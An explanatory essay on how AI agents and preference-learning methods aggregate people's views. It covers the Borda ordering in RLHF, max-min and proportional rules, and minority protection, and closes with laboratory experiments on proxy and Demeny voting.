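Event Horizon defended its agents by asking whether people would rather have 10 humans voting or 10,000 agents that were 90 percent accurate, but the 90 percent was hypothetical. *Training AI to Govern for Us* describes a Stanford class in which 30 students each trained a personal agent in conversation with Claude Haiku 4.5, a newer model than any in the Aarau study. The students had already voted on ten shareholder proposals without knowing that the agents would be tested on them. The paper reports that the agents matched their owners' votes 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Two agents matched all ten votes. One of their owners had asked her agent for the questions it thought she would find hardest, and the other had told his to argue with him.

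An accuracy of 62 percent could be enough if there are many agents and their mistakes are independent. If 55 percent of members support a proposal, it would pass about 60 percent of the time with 150 such agents and more than 99 percent of the time with 10,000.

But agents that run on similar models may make the same mistakes. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) examines a public website where AI agents state opinions and rank proposals for absent users. Each agent interviews its user, keeps notes, and later joins discussions on its own when it judges that it knows enough. The site had 159 agents and 140 discussions when the researchers examined it. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions that agents had written on their own began with "Technical safety governance is".

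The researchers measured how similar the opinions in each discussion were, on a scale where 1 means identical in direction. Opinions that agents wrote on their own averaged 0.745, compared with 0.649 for those written after an interview on the topic. Opinions from agents that users ran elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, were as similar as those from the site's own agents. Longer notes about the user did not make opinions more distinctive. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and similar wording can hide different views, so the evidence is only suggestive. If agents do fall back on a shared default when they know little about their users, adding more agents won't make their mistakes cancel out, and a vote by ten thousand of them could produce a landslide that misrepresents their users.

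## Weighing a minority against a majority

Even if every AI agent reported its user's wishes perfectly, the users would still disagree, so a builder would need an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns many people's preferences into one decision. The choice of rule matters most to minorities, who can get a fair share of what they want under one rule and nothing under another.

Suppose an AI system represents a city's tenants in talks about the housing budget. It can argue for new flats (A), for splitting the money (B), or for repairs to old flats (C). Sixty percent of tenants rank these options A, B, C, and 40 percent rank them C, B, A.

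### How standard preference learning picks a winner

Standard preference learning would score the three options using tenants' pairwise comparisons, then train the system to choose the one with the highest score. It usually uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a tenant prefers A to B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), where r is an option's score.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that these scores rank the options in the same order as the Borda count. This voting rule gives an option one point for each rival that a voter ranks below it. New flats get two points from 60 percent of tenants and none from the rest, averaging 1.2. Splitting the money gets one point from everyone, averaging 1.0, and repairs average 0.8. The system therefore always argues for new flats, although 40 percent of tenants like them least.

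*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a short proof that the best-fitting scores rank options in the same order as the Borda count, which measures each option's total wins over all its rivals. When the model fits the data as well as it can, the total wins it predicts for each option equal the option's actual total. Options with higher scores have more predicted wins, so they must also have more actual wins. In the tenants' case, the best-fitting scores for A, B and C are about 0.27, 0 and −0.27. With these scores, the model predicts that A beats B 57 percent of the time and C 63 percent of the time. The true figures are both 60 percent, so the predicted and actual figures each add up to 120.

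These scores are close, but the last step of training selects only for the highest score, so the size of the gap makes no difference. The result would be the same if the tenants were split 51 to 49. In practice, developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which can preserve some of the minority's influence. If the original model argued for each option equally often, a penalty weight of 1 would have the system argue for repairs 25 percent of the time, and a weight of 0.1 would cut that to 0.4 percent. The minority's influence would then depend on a technical setting unrelated to the minority's size.

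The Borda result assumes unlimited data, with every pair of options compared equally often, and it can differ from majority rule. If 55 percent of people ranked the options A, B, C and 45 percent ranked them B, C, A, then B would win on Borda points, although a majority put A first. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) describes two results that bring preference learning closer to majority rule. In one, the method follows majorities if only a single person judges each comparison. In the other, developers reweight the comparisons. Neither helps the tenants who want repairs, because A beats both other options by majority vote. Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative to RLHF, looks for a policy that no other policy can beat in comparisons, and it also picks A every time.

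*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls one form of this failure "minority erasure", in which averaging smooths away rare but important preferences. Developers may also remove disagreement before averaging. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the makers of alignment datasets treat disagreement between raters as noise and filter out the examples that show it. Such a filter might leave few of the tenants' comparisons to learn from.

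A developer can at least find out that people disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models that estimate a range of scores for each answer rather than a single one. They tested these on a dataset in which some raters had judged answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness, with no labels showing which standard was used. The share of variation that the model could explain from the answers fell to 0.53, compared with 0.89 for the helpfulness data alone and 0.77 for the harmlessness data alone. A similar drop in the tenants' data would suggest to the builder that the tenants disagree in a way that one score per option doesn't show, but it wouldn't show how to settle the dispute.

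### Putting the worse-off group first

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) proposed an early remedy in *MaxMin-RLHF*. They began by showing that a single reward model must serve some groups badly. The gap between what a group gets and the best it could get is at least a constant times ε(1 − η), where η is the group's share of the feedback and ε is how much its preferences differ from other groups'. If a group's share falls from 40 to 10 percent, this minimum gap grows by half.

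They also measured the effect with two groups of raters, simulated by GPT-4, who wanted different kinds of answer. When the groups were equal in size, a single reward model correctly predicted the first group's choices 67 percent of the time and the second group's 70 percent of the time. When the first group was ten times larger, accuracy rose to 72 percent for the majority and fell to 42 percent for the minority, which is worse than the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

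Max-min RLHF trains a separate reward model for each group, then repeatedly adjusts the system to help whichever group is worst off. In Borda points, new flats give the minority 0 and repairs give the majority 0, while splitting the money gives everyone 1, so the rule picks the split. If the system could draw lots, choosing new flats half the time and repairs the other half would also give each group 1 point on average, so this rule alone couldn't decide between splitting the money and drawing lots.

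The method needs to know who belongs to which group. Chakraborty and colleagues can infer this in the following way:

1. Choose the number of groups and start with one reward model for each.
2. Assign each person to the reward model that best explains that person's choices.
3. Retrain each model on the people assigned to it.
4. Repeat until the assignments settle.

In the researchers' test, the method sorted every rater into the correct group after four rounds. But there were only two groups, the researchers had set that number in advance, and GPT-4 played every rater according to a fixed description. Real tenants don't divide into groups as neatly or answer as consistently. The builder also has to record which answers came from the same person, which a privacy policy may forbid.

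A second difficulty is that finding the worst-off group requires comparing scores between groups. The Bradley–Terry model depends only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to all of one group's scores changes none of its predicted choices, but it could make that group look better off than every other. People's choices don't determine what counts as zero for each group, so the builder has to decide.

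Max-min also ignores how large the groups are. If 99 percent of tenants wanted new flats and 1 percent wanted repairs, it would still split the money, and the average score would fall from 1.98 points to 1. The split may be right if the 1 percent would otherwise lose their homes, but it is hard to defend if they just prefer older buildings.

### Giving each group its share

Under a proportional rule, a group's influence matches its size. In the simplest version, the system picks a tenant at random and argues for that tenant's first choice, so it would argue for new flats 60 percent of the time and repairs 40 percent. Social choice theorists call this rule random dictatorship. Tenants can't gain by lying about their first choice, and *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses random dictatorship as its main example of a rule with this property.

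Choosing options in proportion to their first-choice support suits repeated decisions. A system that writes ten submissions to the council could argue for new flats in six and repairs in four. But if there is only one vote on the budget, a lottery decides whether the minority gets everything or nothing. The rule also never picks a compromise that nobody ranks first, because it counts only first choices.

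Kim and colleagues wanted a method that is close to proportional but needs only pairwise comparisons, with no information about who made them. They set out two new requirements, or axioms:

- Population-proportional alignment: the probability of choosing an option, divided by the share of people who rank it first, must never fall below some positive number α. If α is 1, the result is exactly proportional.
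- Population-bounded manipulability: a group that lies about its preferences can't raise the probability of its favourite above γ₁ times its share plus γ₂, where γ₁ is positive and the two numbers add up to 1. Only a group that includes everyone can then make sure of getting its way.

Standard RLHF fails both. In one of the paper's examples, 30 percent of people rank three options A, B, C, 45 percent rank them B, A, C, and 25 percent rank them C, A, B. A wins with 1.3 Borda points to B's 1.2. If the 45 percent pretend A is their last choice, A drops to 0.85 and B wins every time.

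Exact proportionality is impossible with pairwise comparisons alone, because different populations can produce the same comparisons. Suppose that in a second city, 20 percent of tenants rank the options A, B, C, 40 percent rank them B, A, C, and 40 percent rank them C, A, B. As in the first city, 60 percent prefer A to B, 60 percent A to C, and 60 percent B to C. But 40 percent of tenants in the second city rank B first, whereas nobody in the first city did. A method that uses only these totals must give both cities the same result, which can't be exactly proportional in both.

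The comparisons do set an upper limit on how many tenants can rank an option first. If only 40 percent of tenants prefer B to A, at most 40 percent can rank B first. The method of Kim and colleagues takes the lowest of these limits for each option and chooses options in proportion to them. Here the limits are 60, 40 and 40 percent, so in both cities the system argues for new flats 43 percent of the time and for each of the other options 29 percent of the time. Every option gets at least 71 percent of its proportional share in either city. In the first city, however, the system often argues for a compromise that no tenant ranks first.

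The guarantee weakens as the number of options grows. Kim and colleagues prove that no method using only pairwise comparisons can always guarantee a group more than 2/M of its share, where M is the number of options, or a tenth of its share with 20 options. Manipulation is limited but possible. If the tenants who want repairs pretended to prefer new flats to splitting the money, the limit for B would drop to zero, and repairs would rise from 29 to 40 percent. New flats would also rise, to 60 percent, so the lie would benefit only those who care about nothing but repairs.

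In a test on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, RLHF's choice beat a randomly chosen film in 78 percent of comparisons but left some groups with nothing. The new method won only 60 percent of comparisons, but its worst-served group got 49 percent of its proportional share. A setting lets developers move gradually from one result to the other. No rule can be proportional and also always choose the option that beats every other by majority vote, so developers have to trade some proportionality for majority support, or the reverse.

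So far the method has worked much better for recommending films than for training chatbots. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model to answer questions about favourite colours for 1,000 simulated people. The worst-served group got about 9 percent of its share, compared with almost nothing under a standard method. They also tested a set of ordinary instructions, where 80 percent of simulated raters wanted answers for one level of expertise and 20 percent for another. There the worst-served group got 14 percent of its share, compared with 13 percent under the standard method. A model sorted the answers into groups for this second test and probably made mistakes.

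Extra information can solve the problem of the two cities. Splitting the money, option B, is a compromise between the other two, so perhaps nobody ranks it last. If so, anyone who prefers A or C to B must rank that option first, and the comparisons reveal the exact share of tenants who rank each option first. A builder can also tell the cities apart by asking each tenant two questions and recording which answers came from the same person. In the first city, everyone who prefers B to A also prefers C to B, while in the second, nobody who prefers B to A does. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) studies how many comparisons each person must make for this kind of inference to work in general.

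### When there are several places to fill

A builder doesn't always have to reduce people's views to one answer. If the tenants' system can send five speakers to a council hearing, it can give both sides a voice without drawing lots. Suppose there are 100 tenants, and each says which candidates they would accept as speakers. Sixty approve only candidates who favour new flats, and 40 approve only candidates who favour repairs. Choosing the five most popular candidates would send five speakers for new flats and none for repairs.

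Justified representation rules this out. If n people fill k places, any n/k of them who all approve the same candidate can claim a place, so here it takes 20 tenants. The basic version requires that at least one of them approve of somebody who was chosen. Connor (2026), in *Learning Proportional Committees from Violation Feedback*, works with two stronger versions. Both apply to a group of at least ℓn/k people, which is large enough for ℓ places, if all its members approve some candidate whom the rule left out:

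- Under PJR+, the members must between them approve at least ℓ of those chosen.
- Under EJR+, at least one member must personally approve at least ℓ of those chosen.

The 40 tenants who want repairs can claim two speakers under either version. The versions can differ when members of a group approve different options. Suppose two people are filling two places, and one approves P and R while the other approves Q and R. Choosing P and Q satisfies PJR+ because together they approve both. It fails EJR+ because each person approves only one of the two, and R, which both approve, was left out. A choice that satisfies EJR+ always exists, and a computer can quickly check whether a given choice does.

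These definitions assume that every voter has judged every candidate. Nobody will do that when there are thousands of candidates, or thousands of written statements from which the system must choose five. Connor describes earlier work that handles incomplete votes by choosing carefully what to ask, assuming some pattern in the missing answers, or using a sample of ballots.

Connor's own method collects no ballots in advance. The system proposes a list, and if the list breaks the rule, the system receives the name of one candidate whom an underrepresented group wanted. For PJR+, it keeps every candidate named, and at most k lists are rejected, however many voters there are, so the tenants would reject at most five. For EJR+, a version that removes candidates at random needs at most about 57 rejections on average for five places. But an auditor who can see everyone's approvals, or the groups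 themselves, must notice each violation. If the method relies on the groups to object, tenants who ignore the process will look satisfied with any list.

A system could also present several complete rankings instead of several speakers. Halpern, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Proportionality in Ranking Compression*, study how to reduce many people's rankings to a few while keeping them proportional. For example, the tenants' system could present five rankings, three with new flats first and two with repairs first. Some forms of proportionality are always achievable, but it isn't always possible to match the population on every pairwise comparison unless the options lie along a line, as the tenants' do.

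*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) applies related ideas to LMArena, a website that ranks language models by fitting the Bradley–Terry model to users' comparisons. In the paper's example, 60 percent of users rank six models from a to f, and 40 percent rank them from f to a. The leaderboard's top three are a, b and c, which the 40 percent like least. In another population with exactly the same comparisons, everyone's favourite is in the top three.

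The proposed remedy is local stability, which requires that, for every k, no more than a 1/k share of users prefer any single model outside the top k to every model in it. The top three in the example fail because 40 percent of users prefer f to all of them, and the limit is a third. The tenants who want repairs would get less from this rule. A top two of A and B would pass, since the tenants' 40 percent is below the limit of half.

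Haghtalab and colleagues prove that their method keeps unhappy groups below a fixed multiple of 1/k, where k is the length of the list. The multiple is about 16 for a single list and 64 for a full ranking, so the guarantee rules nothing out for lists as short as most people read. The method did much better in simulations of 20 leading models, with user groups based on LMArena's categories of prompts. When users within each category largely agreed, the existing ranking broke local stability in its top four and top five, while the new rankings never did. The method has to choose which models each user compares, so it can't repair an existing dataset. It also guarantees only that a large group gets something it likes near the top, which is weaker than a proportional share.

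### From a sample to a population

Developers can't ask everyone the AI represents about every issue. *Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) treats this as a machine learning problem. The system sees a random sample of views, each from one person on one issue, and has to choose a policy for the whole population on all issues. That policy may overfit, meaning that it suits the sample but not the rest of the population.

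For yes-or-no issues, Qiu proves that a policy's support in the sample will probably be within ε of its support in the population if the sample size is at least

(c/ε²) · V · (log V + log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)).

Here c is a constant and δ is the chance of failure. V, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, measures how flexible the set of possible policies is: the largest number of issues on which those policies can produce every combination of yes and no. Halving the error takes a little over four times as many answers. A system that can choose its position separately on each of 1,000 issues needs far more data than one that must choose between two party programmes.

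Qiu proves a version of Arrow's impossibility theorem for issues with three or more options. Roughly, no method based on samples can always respect unanimous preferences, rank two options without regard to what people think of a third, and settle on a stable answer as the sample grows. A second theorem covers issues that constrain one another, such as projects that share a budget, and identifies the kind of cycle among preferences that causes the conflict. Builders therefore have to choose which of these properties to give up, however much data they collect.

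Qiu's guarantee for yes-or-no issues favors majorities because it scores a policy by how often the policy agrees with a randomly chosen person on a randomly chosen issue. If the same 60 percent of tenants oppose the same 40 percent on everything, a policy that always sides with the 60 percent scores 0.6, and siding with the 40 percent on any issue lowers the score. A larger sample does not help the minority, since it only makes the system more reliable at identifying the majority's position.

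### Groups that gave little or no feedback

All these methods depend on the feedback they receive. Qiu's bound requires a random sample of the population, and Kim and colleagues define the population as the people who made the comparisons. If tenants who want repairs are 40 percent of the city but supply only 10 percent of the comparisons, a proportional rule gives them a 10 percent share. The table shows how often the system would argue for each option as these tenants' share of the feedback falls.

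| Rule | They give 40% of feedback | They give 10% | They give none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest Borda score (RLHF) | A always | A always | A always |
| First choice of a random person | A 60%, C 40% | A 90%, C 10% | A always |
| In proportion to upper limits | A 43%, B 29%, C 29% | A 82%, B 9%, C 9% | A always |
| Max-min | B always | B always | A always |

Max-min protects the smaller group best, as long as that group still appears in the feedback, because it doesn't weight groups by size. But it can't protect a group that is missing from the feedback entirely. No rule that relies on feedback alone can distinguish a city where nobody wants repairs from one where everybody who wants them stayed silent.

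A builder who knows the true shares from another source can use them to correct the data. Giving each comparison from the minority a weight of four and each from the majority a weight of two thirds would restore the 60–40 split. This is ordinary survey weighting, and it fails if the tenants who answered differ from those who didn't. It also requires the builder to know which tenants belong to the minority, which is difficult because records may list age and address but not who wants repairs.

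The public-input projects that AI companies have run so far reached few of the people their models affect, so applying a proportional rule to the data would reproduce the same gaps. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports that nobody has yet applied methods from social choice theory or pluralistic alignment to a widely available model. Finding out who is missing from the data would probably help left-out people more than replacing the Borda count with a better rule.

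### When a minority is owed more than its share

A minority with vital interests at stake may need more than proportional influence. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to American colleges and learns from its users' comparisons of its answers. Most users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less. Most students are spared some text that bores them, but a few low-income students may miss out on a degree because they don't hear about the grants.

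Suppose that reading about the grants leaves 80 of 100 students one unit worse off each and the other 20 ten units better off each. Mentioning the grants then does 120 units more good than harm. If the 20 gained only two units each, it would do 40 units more harm than good. In both cases, the students' comparisons split 80 to 20 against mentioning the grants. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons can't always reveal which option does more good on average, because people say which answer they prefer but not by how much. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* adds that raters can't separate what they want for themselves from what they think is good for the public. For example, a rich student can't indicate that she would gladly skip a paragraph so that a poorer student could read it.

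The other strong case is permanent defeat. Casella, Palfrey and Riezman (2005), in *Minorities and Storable Votes*, describe 100 citizens who decide three issues by majority vote. The same 55 always oppose the same 45. The groups care about the issues to different degrees:

| Issue | Gain to each of the 55 if they win | Gain to each of the 45 if they win |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
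| 3 | 1 | 3 |

The majority of 55 wins every issue, however many there are, so the result is the same as if the other 45 had no vote. Casella and colleagues object that this is both unfair and wasteful. On the third issue, the majority gains 55 units in total, while the minority would have gained 135. Trading votes can't help, because the majority already wins every issue and has nothing to gain from a trade.

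The obvious objection to giving a minority extra weight is that it treats people unequally. A tenant who wants new flats could fairly ask why her vote should count for less because many other people agree with her. Almost everyone is in a minority on something, so every group would have a reason to claim special treatment. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Brighouse and Fleurbaey avoid part of this problem by weighting people's interests instead of the strength of their feelings, but somebody then has to measure those interests.

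Fixed extra weight also works badly in practice. The 45 citizens win nothing until each of their votes counts as more than about 1.22 ordinary votes, and above that weight they win all three issues. The total gain then falls from 330 units to 270, and the larger group becomes the one that always loses.

Casella and colleagues reply to the objection with storable votes, a rule that gives each person the same number of votes and lets them spend several on one issue. In an example where each citizen has three votes, if the majority spends one on each issue and the minority spends all three on the last, the minority wins that issue by 135 votes to 55. The total gain rises to 410. The majority has more votes overall and can still win any issue it cares about enough, so the minority tends to win where it cares a great deal and the majority cares little. In laboratory experiments, people often failed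 to use the best strategy, but they spent more votes on issues that mattered more to them, which was enough to bring the results close to the theory's predictions.

This reply answers the complaint about unequal votes, and it makes the minority's influence depend on repeatedly disagreeing with the majority, whatever its ethnicity or religion. It does less for people who are silent. Somebody has to decide which issues to use their votes on, and an AI representative trained on comparisons can learn which options they prefer but not which issues matter most to them. It would have to ask them directly, for instance by having each tenant divide ten points among the issues on the council's agenda. Abstainers also have a weaker claim to protection from permanent defeat than people who vote and keep losing, because nobody knows whether abstainers would lose.

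Saving up votes doesn't reliably protect vital interests either, since a group may have used up its votes by the time it most needs to win. Casella and colleagues note that constitutions and courts already protect basic rights regardless of votes, but not a minority's ordinary preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that developers ask people for principles that everyone could accept, or that favour the worst off, instead of adding up preferences. A city could combine protected rights with saved votes by ruling that no budget may leave a flat unfit to live in, and giving every tenant an equal stock of votes on everything else. Tenants with damp bedrooms would then get their repairs even if they were 1 percent of the city and had never answered a survey.

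## Letting someone else vote for those who cannot

If a rule gives every tenant the same number of votes, five-year-old tenants get votes too. Either someone casts those votes for them or the votes go unused. A proxy vote is one that a person casts on behalf of someone who cannot, and economists have tested proxy votes in laboratories since 2014.

Companies use an older kind of proxy voting, in which a shareholder who can't attend a meeting picks someone else to vote. *Proxy Voting for Better Outcomes* (2016) models this by assuming that inactive voters give their votes to the active voter whose position is nearest their own. Shareholders who dislike how a proxy voted can pick another next time, but a five-year-old can't, so the law has to choose who holds the child's vote and tell that person what it is for. The law can do little to enforce that instruction, because ballots are secret and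 nobody can see how the holder cast the child's vote.

### Giving parents their children's votes

In 1986 the demographer Paul Demeny suggested that parents should "exercise the children's voting rights until they come of age". Corak (2012), in *How to give children the vote*, notes that Demeny mentioned the idea only briefly, on the last page of an article about low birth rates, but it now carries his name. Between the world wars, the French protectorates of Tunisia and Morocco had already given a second vote to fathers of four or more children. The German parliament has debated Demeny voting and the drafters of Hungary's constitution considered it, but neither country adopted it.

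Corak argues that every citizen should have the right to vote from birth, with parents exercising it for their children. Supporters also point out that families are under-represented. *母親のパラドックス* ("The Mothers' Paradox", Kamijo 2019) notes that a couple without children has one vote per person, while a family of two parents and two children has half a vote per person. A third argument is that parents care more about the future than other people do, so giving them more votes would offset the growing number of elderly voters.

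The main objection to Demeny voting is that a mother of three would cast more votes than her childless sister. Kamijo, Hizen and Saijo accept in *Hearing the voice of future generations* (2015) that it violates anonymity, the principle that a result should not depend on who cast which vote. Its fairness depends on whether the extra votes belong to the parents or to the children. JD Vance, later US vice president, treated them as the parents' own when he said in 2021 that parents "should have more power" than people without children. According to National Catholic Register's *Should Parents Vote on Behalf of Their Kids?*, the law professors Joshua Kleinfeld and Stephen Sachs defend the proposal by arguing that the votes belong to the children, who make up nearly a quarter of American citizens, and that parents already represent their children in almost every other legal matter.

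If the votes do belong to the children, a 16-year-old who disagrees with her father should be able to object to how he uses hers. In *Give Children the Vote* (2021), Wall proposes that anyone could take over their own proxy vote at any age simply by claiming it. Kleinfeld and Sachs concentrate on dividing the votes between parents, so that a mother and father of three would get one and a half proxy votes each. Derek Muller, an expert on election law, called the mechanics "very messy".

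In 2004, a member of the German parliament raised the other common objection, that parents could abuse the vote. Demeny voting assumes, much as James Mill did, that parents' interests include their children's. Support for it seems to depend partly on who would get the votes. *Does Voting Solve the Intergenerational Sustainability Dilemma?* (Katsuki and Hizen, 2020) cites a Japanese survey in which 68 percent of parents with children under the voting age approved of it, compared with 45 percent of adults without children. Only 32 percent of parents with older children approved, although they presumably care about their children too.

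### What the extra votes might do to public spending

No country's records show how Demeny voting affects budgets, so economists have used models. *Changing Demography by Changing Democracy* (Boffa, Reggiani and colleagues, 2026) uses a probabilistic voting model, in which parties don't know exactly how each person will vote but know that people are more likely to support whoever offers them more. Parties therefore settle on a compromise that weights each group by its votes. In this paper, they divide the budget between a public good that benefits people now and an investment, such as early child care, that makes today's newborns more productive later.

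Suppose a town has 30 parents, who want to spend 60 percent of the budget on the investment, and 70 non-parents, who want to spend 20 percent. In a simple version of the model, the parties settle on the average of what voters want, which is 32 percent. If the parents also vote on behalf of 40 children, they cast 70 of the 140 votes, and the investment rises to 40 percent.

Boffa and colleagues also let the people in their model decide whether to have children. A couple making that decision needs to know whether there will still be public child care in five years, and they have little reason to rely on a government's promise if the next government can break it. Proxy votes make the promise more credible, because later governments will have to compete for the votes that come with each child. As a result, both the birth rate and future-oriented spending rise in the model. Under some conditions,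 even people without children are better off in the long run.

*Fertility and Welfare under Demeny Voting* (Grechyna and Vaithianathan, 2024) models a country where more spending on children means lower pensions. In the model, giving children votes makes every age group better off when the birth rate is low, but worse off when it is high. The effect differs because the money available for pensions depends on the number of workers per retiree. Spending on child care can itself change the birth rate, so a voting rule that suits a country at first may not suit it a generation later.

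The parents in the town example don't have to be unselfish, since child care helps them as well as their children. A tax cut that the children will have to repay is a harder case, because parents gain from it now. Laboratory experiments have mostly tested this harder kind of choice.

### What people do with a second ballot

Kamijo, Hizen and Saijo put 111 Japanese students into groups of three. Two members played the present generation and voted, while the third played the future generation and had to accept the result. The options were 700 yen for each voter and 300 for the third person, 500 for everyone, or 300 for each voter and 700 for the third person. In about half the sessions, the sums were twice as large.

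Everyone first cast one ballot. The researchers then gave one voter in each group a second ballot and asked that person to cast it for the future generation. They told the holder that they were free to use it however they liked and would get no reward for doing as asked. Of the 30 holders who had chosen the selfish option in the first vote, 16 cast both ballots for it. Only one of the other seven holders did. Overall, the selfish option's share of the vote did not change significantly.

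Three later experiments used similar instructions. Kamijo, Hizen and colleagues (2019), in *Voting on Behalf of a Future Generation*, recruited 321 students and offered two options with the same total payout, either 500 yen for everyone or 600 yen for each voter and 300 yen for the third person. Katsuki and Hizen had 144 students play a game with six successive generations. Miyake, Hizen and Saijo (2023), in *Proxy Voting for Future Generations*, recruited 54 visitors to a university festival, many of them parents.

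| Experiment | Participants | Cost to each voter of the generous choice | Proxy votes cast for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kamijo and colleagues, 2015 | Students | 200 yen or more | 54% of holders used at least one vote |
| *Voting on Behalf of a Future Generation* | Students | 100 yen | About 70% |
| Katsuki and Hizen | Students | 300 yen | About 50% |
| Miyake and colleagues | General public | 400 yen or more | 72% |

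So between half and three quarters of holders did roughly what the researchers asked, even though nothing forced them to. The instruction has some effect, since only 31 percent of holders in the 2019 experiment chose the equal split with their own ballot. But in the two experiments that compared holders with their own earlier votes, nearly all the misuse came from people who had already voted selfishly. In the festival experiment, five of the nine holders who had voted selfishly with one ballot also used the second for themselves, while none of the nine who had voted unselfishly did. Choosing holders who already care about the people represented may therefore matter at least as much as how the instruction is worded.

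Choosing proxy voters by sex is less promising. In the first experiment, 12 of 21 men kept both votes for themselves, compared with 4 of 16 women. That result would support a proposal to give children's votes to mothers, but Miyake and colleagues found no such difference.

Even when holders use the votes well, the results may barely improve. In Katsuki and Hizen's game, each group of three chose between sharing 3,600 yen and sharing 2,700. Taking the larger sum reduced what the next group could earn from either option by 900 yen. In simulations of many sequences of groups, based on the students' votes, groups chose the smaller, sustainable sum 9 percent of the time when each member had one vote, 15 percent when one member also had a proxy vote, and 17 percent when all three did. Giving everyone an extra vote for later generations worked at least as well as giving it to one member, and it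 avoids the complaint about unequal votes.

### How people without the extra ballot react

Most voters would still have only one ballot under Demeny voting, but they may change how they use it. In the 2015 experiment, 18 of the voters who stayed at one ballot had first chosen an option that was fair or generous to the future generation. When the other voter in their group got a second ballot, 10 of the 18 switched to the selfish option. All 19 who had first chosen the selfish option kept it. Everyone had voted under the ordinary rule first, so some people may have just had second thoughts, but then one would expect a few to have switched away from the selfish option too.

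The 2019 experiment tested whether the reason given for the second ballot made a difference. One theory predicts that people with less power will vote more generously because it costs them less. When two people have one vote each, changing one vote changes the result half the time, so a vote for the equal split costs the voter 50 yen on average. If the other person has two ballots and casts both the same way, the single ballot can't change the result, so a generous vote costs the voter nothing.

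The students did not behave like this. When the researchers gave no reason for the second ballot, 30 percent of single-ballot voters supported the equal split, compared with 35 percent under ordinary voting. This drop is small and could be due to chance. When the researchers explained that the second ballot was for the future generation, support was 38 percent, compared with 37 percent under ordinary voting. The explanation raised support by 10 to 12 percentage points after adjustment for other differences between the students. People may resent someone else's extra vote less if they think there is a good reason for it, or they may expect the generous option to win and prefer to be on the winning side.

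This is hard to reconcile with the 2015 experiment, in which the researchers also explained the second ballot. The later experiment is better evidence because it was larger and varied the order of the votes, though generosity also cost less in it. Miyake and colleagues' results look more like those from 2015. Of the eight single-ballot voters who had chosen a fair or generous option, four switched to one that gave the future generation less.

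The other voter's reaction matters because a holder who casts the two ballots differently leaves the decision to that voter, who has only one. In the 2019 experiment, 31 percent of holders voted for the equal split with their own ballot and about 70 percent with the proxy ballot. If everyone who voted for it with their own ballot also did so with the proxy, 39 percent cast their two ballots differently. With 38 percent of single-ballot voters supporting it, the equal split would win about 46 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent under ordinary voting. But if half of those supporters had switched to voting against it, as in 2015, it would win only 38 percent of the time, and the proxy votes would lose nearly all their benefit.

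### Parents and the mothers' paradox

Experiments with students can't show how parents would use their children's votes. Miyake and colleagues gave people with children under the voting age priority for the proxy votes, and these parents made up 11 of the 18 proxy holders. Three of them used the proxy vote for their own benefit, as did two of the other seven holders. Older people were more generous, and most of the parents were older. After adjusting for age, the researchers found that parents were less generous than non-parents. That finding is fragile because only six of the non-parents who voted were as old as the parents. The parents were also voting on behalf of a stranger in the room, and they might treat their own child better.

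Kamijo's online study came closer to the real situation. The 2,000 participants each received 100 yen and voted on how much of it everyone should give to a non-profit organisation whose work benefits future generations. The median vote set the amount, which gave people no reason to lie. If the median is 60 yen, someone who wants to give 40 can't lower it by voting for 0, because both votes fall below the median. Half the participants had children under 18, and under proxy voting these parents cast a second vote on their children's behalf.

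Proxy voting reduced donations. Under ordinary voting, mothers of children under 18 voted to give about 12 yen more than other women, after adjusting for income, education, age and other traits. Under proxy voting, this difference almost vanished. Men gave about the same under both rules, whether or not they had young children. The ballots parents cast for their children gave the lowest amounts. Kamijo suggests that the second ballot made mothers think about their own child's interests rather than future generations in general.

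On that reading, the mothers didn't abuse the vote. A family that keeps its 100 yen can spend it on the child, so a mother who votes against the donation may represent her child faithfully but represent people born in 2060 poorly. The experiment therefore counts against using children's votes to protect future generations, but not against using them to represent children. One result does favour proxies. In a later online experiment, summarised in *超高齢化社会の歪みを正す投票制度に関する理論及び実験研究* (Kamijo, 2024), proxy voting led people to take a longer view of when economic policies should reach their goals, though it did not change which policies they preferred.

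### A proxy or a vote of one's own

Children will eventually vote for themselves, and some excluded people could do so now. *Votes for excluded minorities and the voting behavior of the existing majority* (Hizen, Kamijo and Tamura, 2023) compared giving an excluded minority the vote with giving members of the majority proxy votes to cast for it, in a laboratory experiment. Giving the minority the vote increased the share of votes in its favour, though by less than expected, while proxy votes did not increase it.

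Under both rules, some members of the majority changed their votes to protect their own payoffs. Suppose 20 of 100 voters side with an excluded group of 20. If the group gets the vote, its side should have 40 of 120 votes, or 33 percent. If eight of its original supporters then switch sides, its share falls to 27 percent, still above the original 20 percent. When the minority casts its own votes, a selfish proxy can't use them against it.

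Belschner, Faleide and colleagues (2026), in *Representation by proxy?*, looked for signs that voters and politicians already act as informal proxies for two groups that the law excludes from voting, under-age people and migrants. Voters could do this because they happen to want the same things as the excluded group, or because they support the group's claims out of solidarity. The researchers surveyed 27,465 citizens and 1,185 national politicians in 14 countries.

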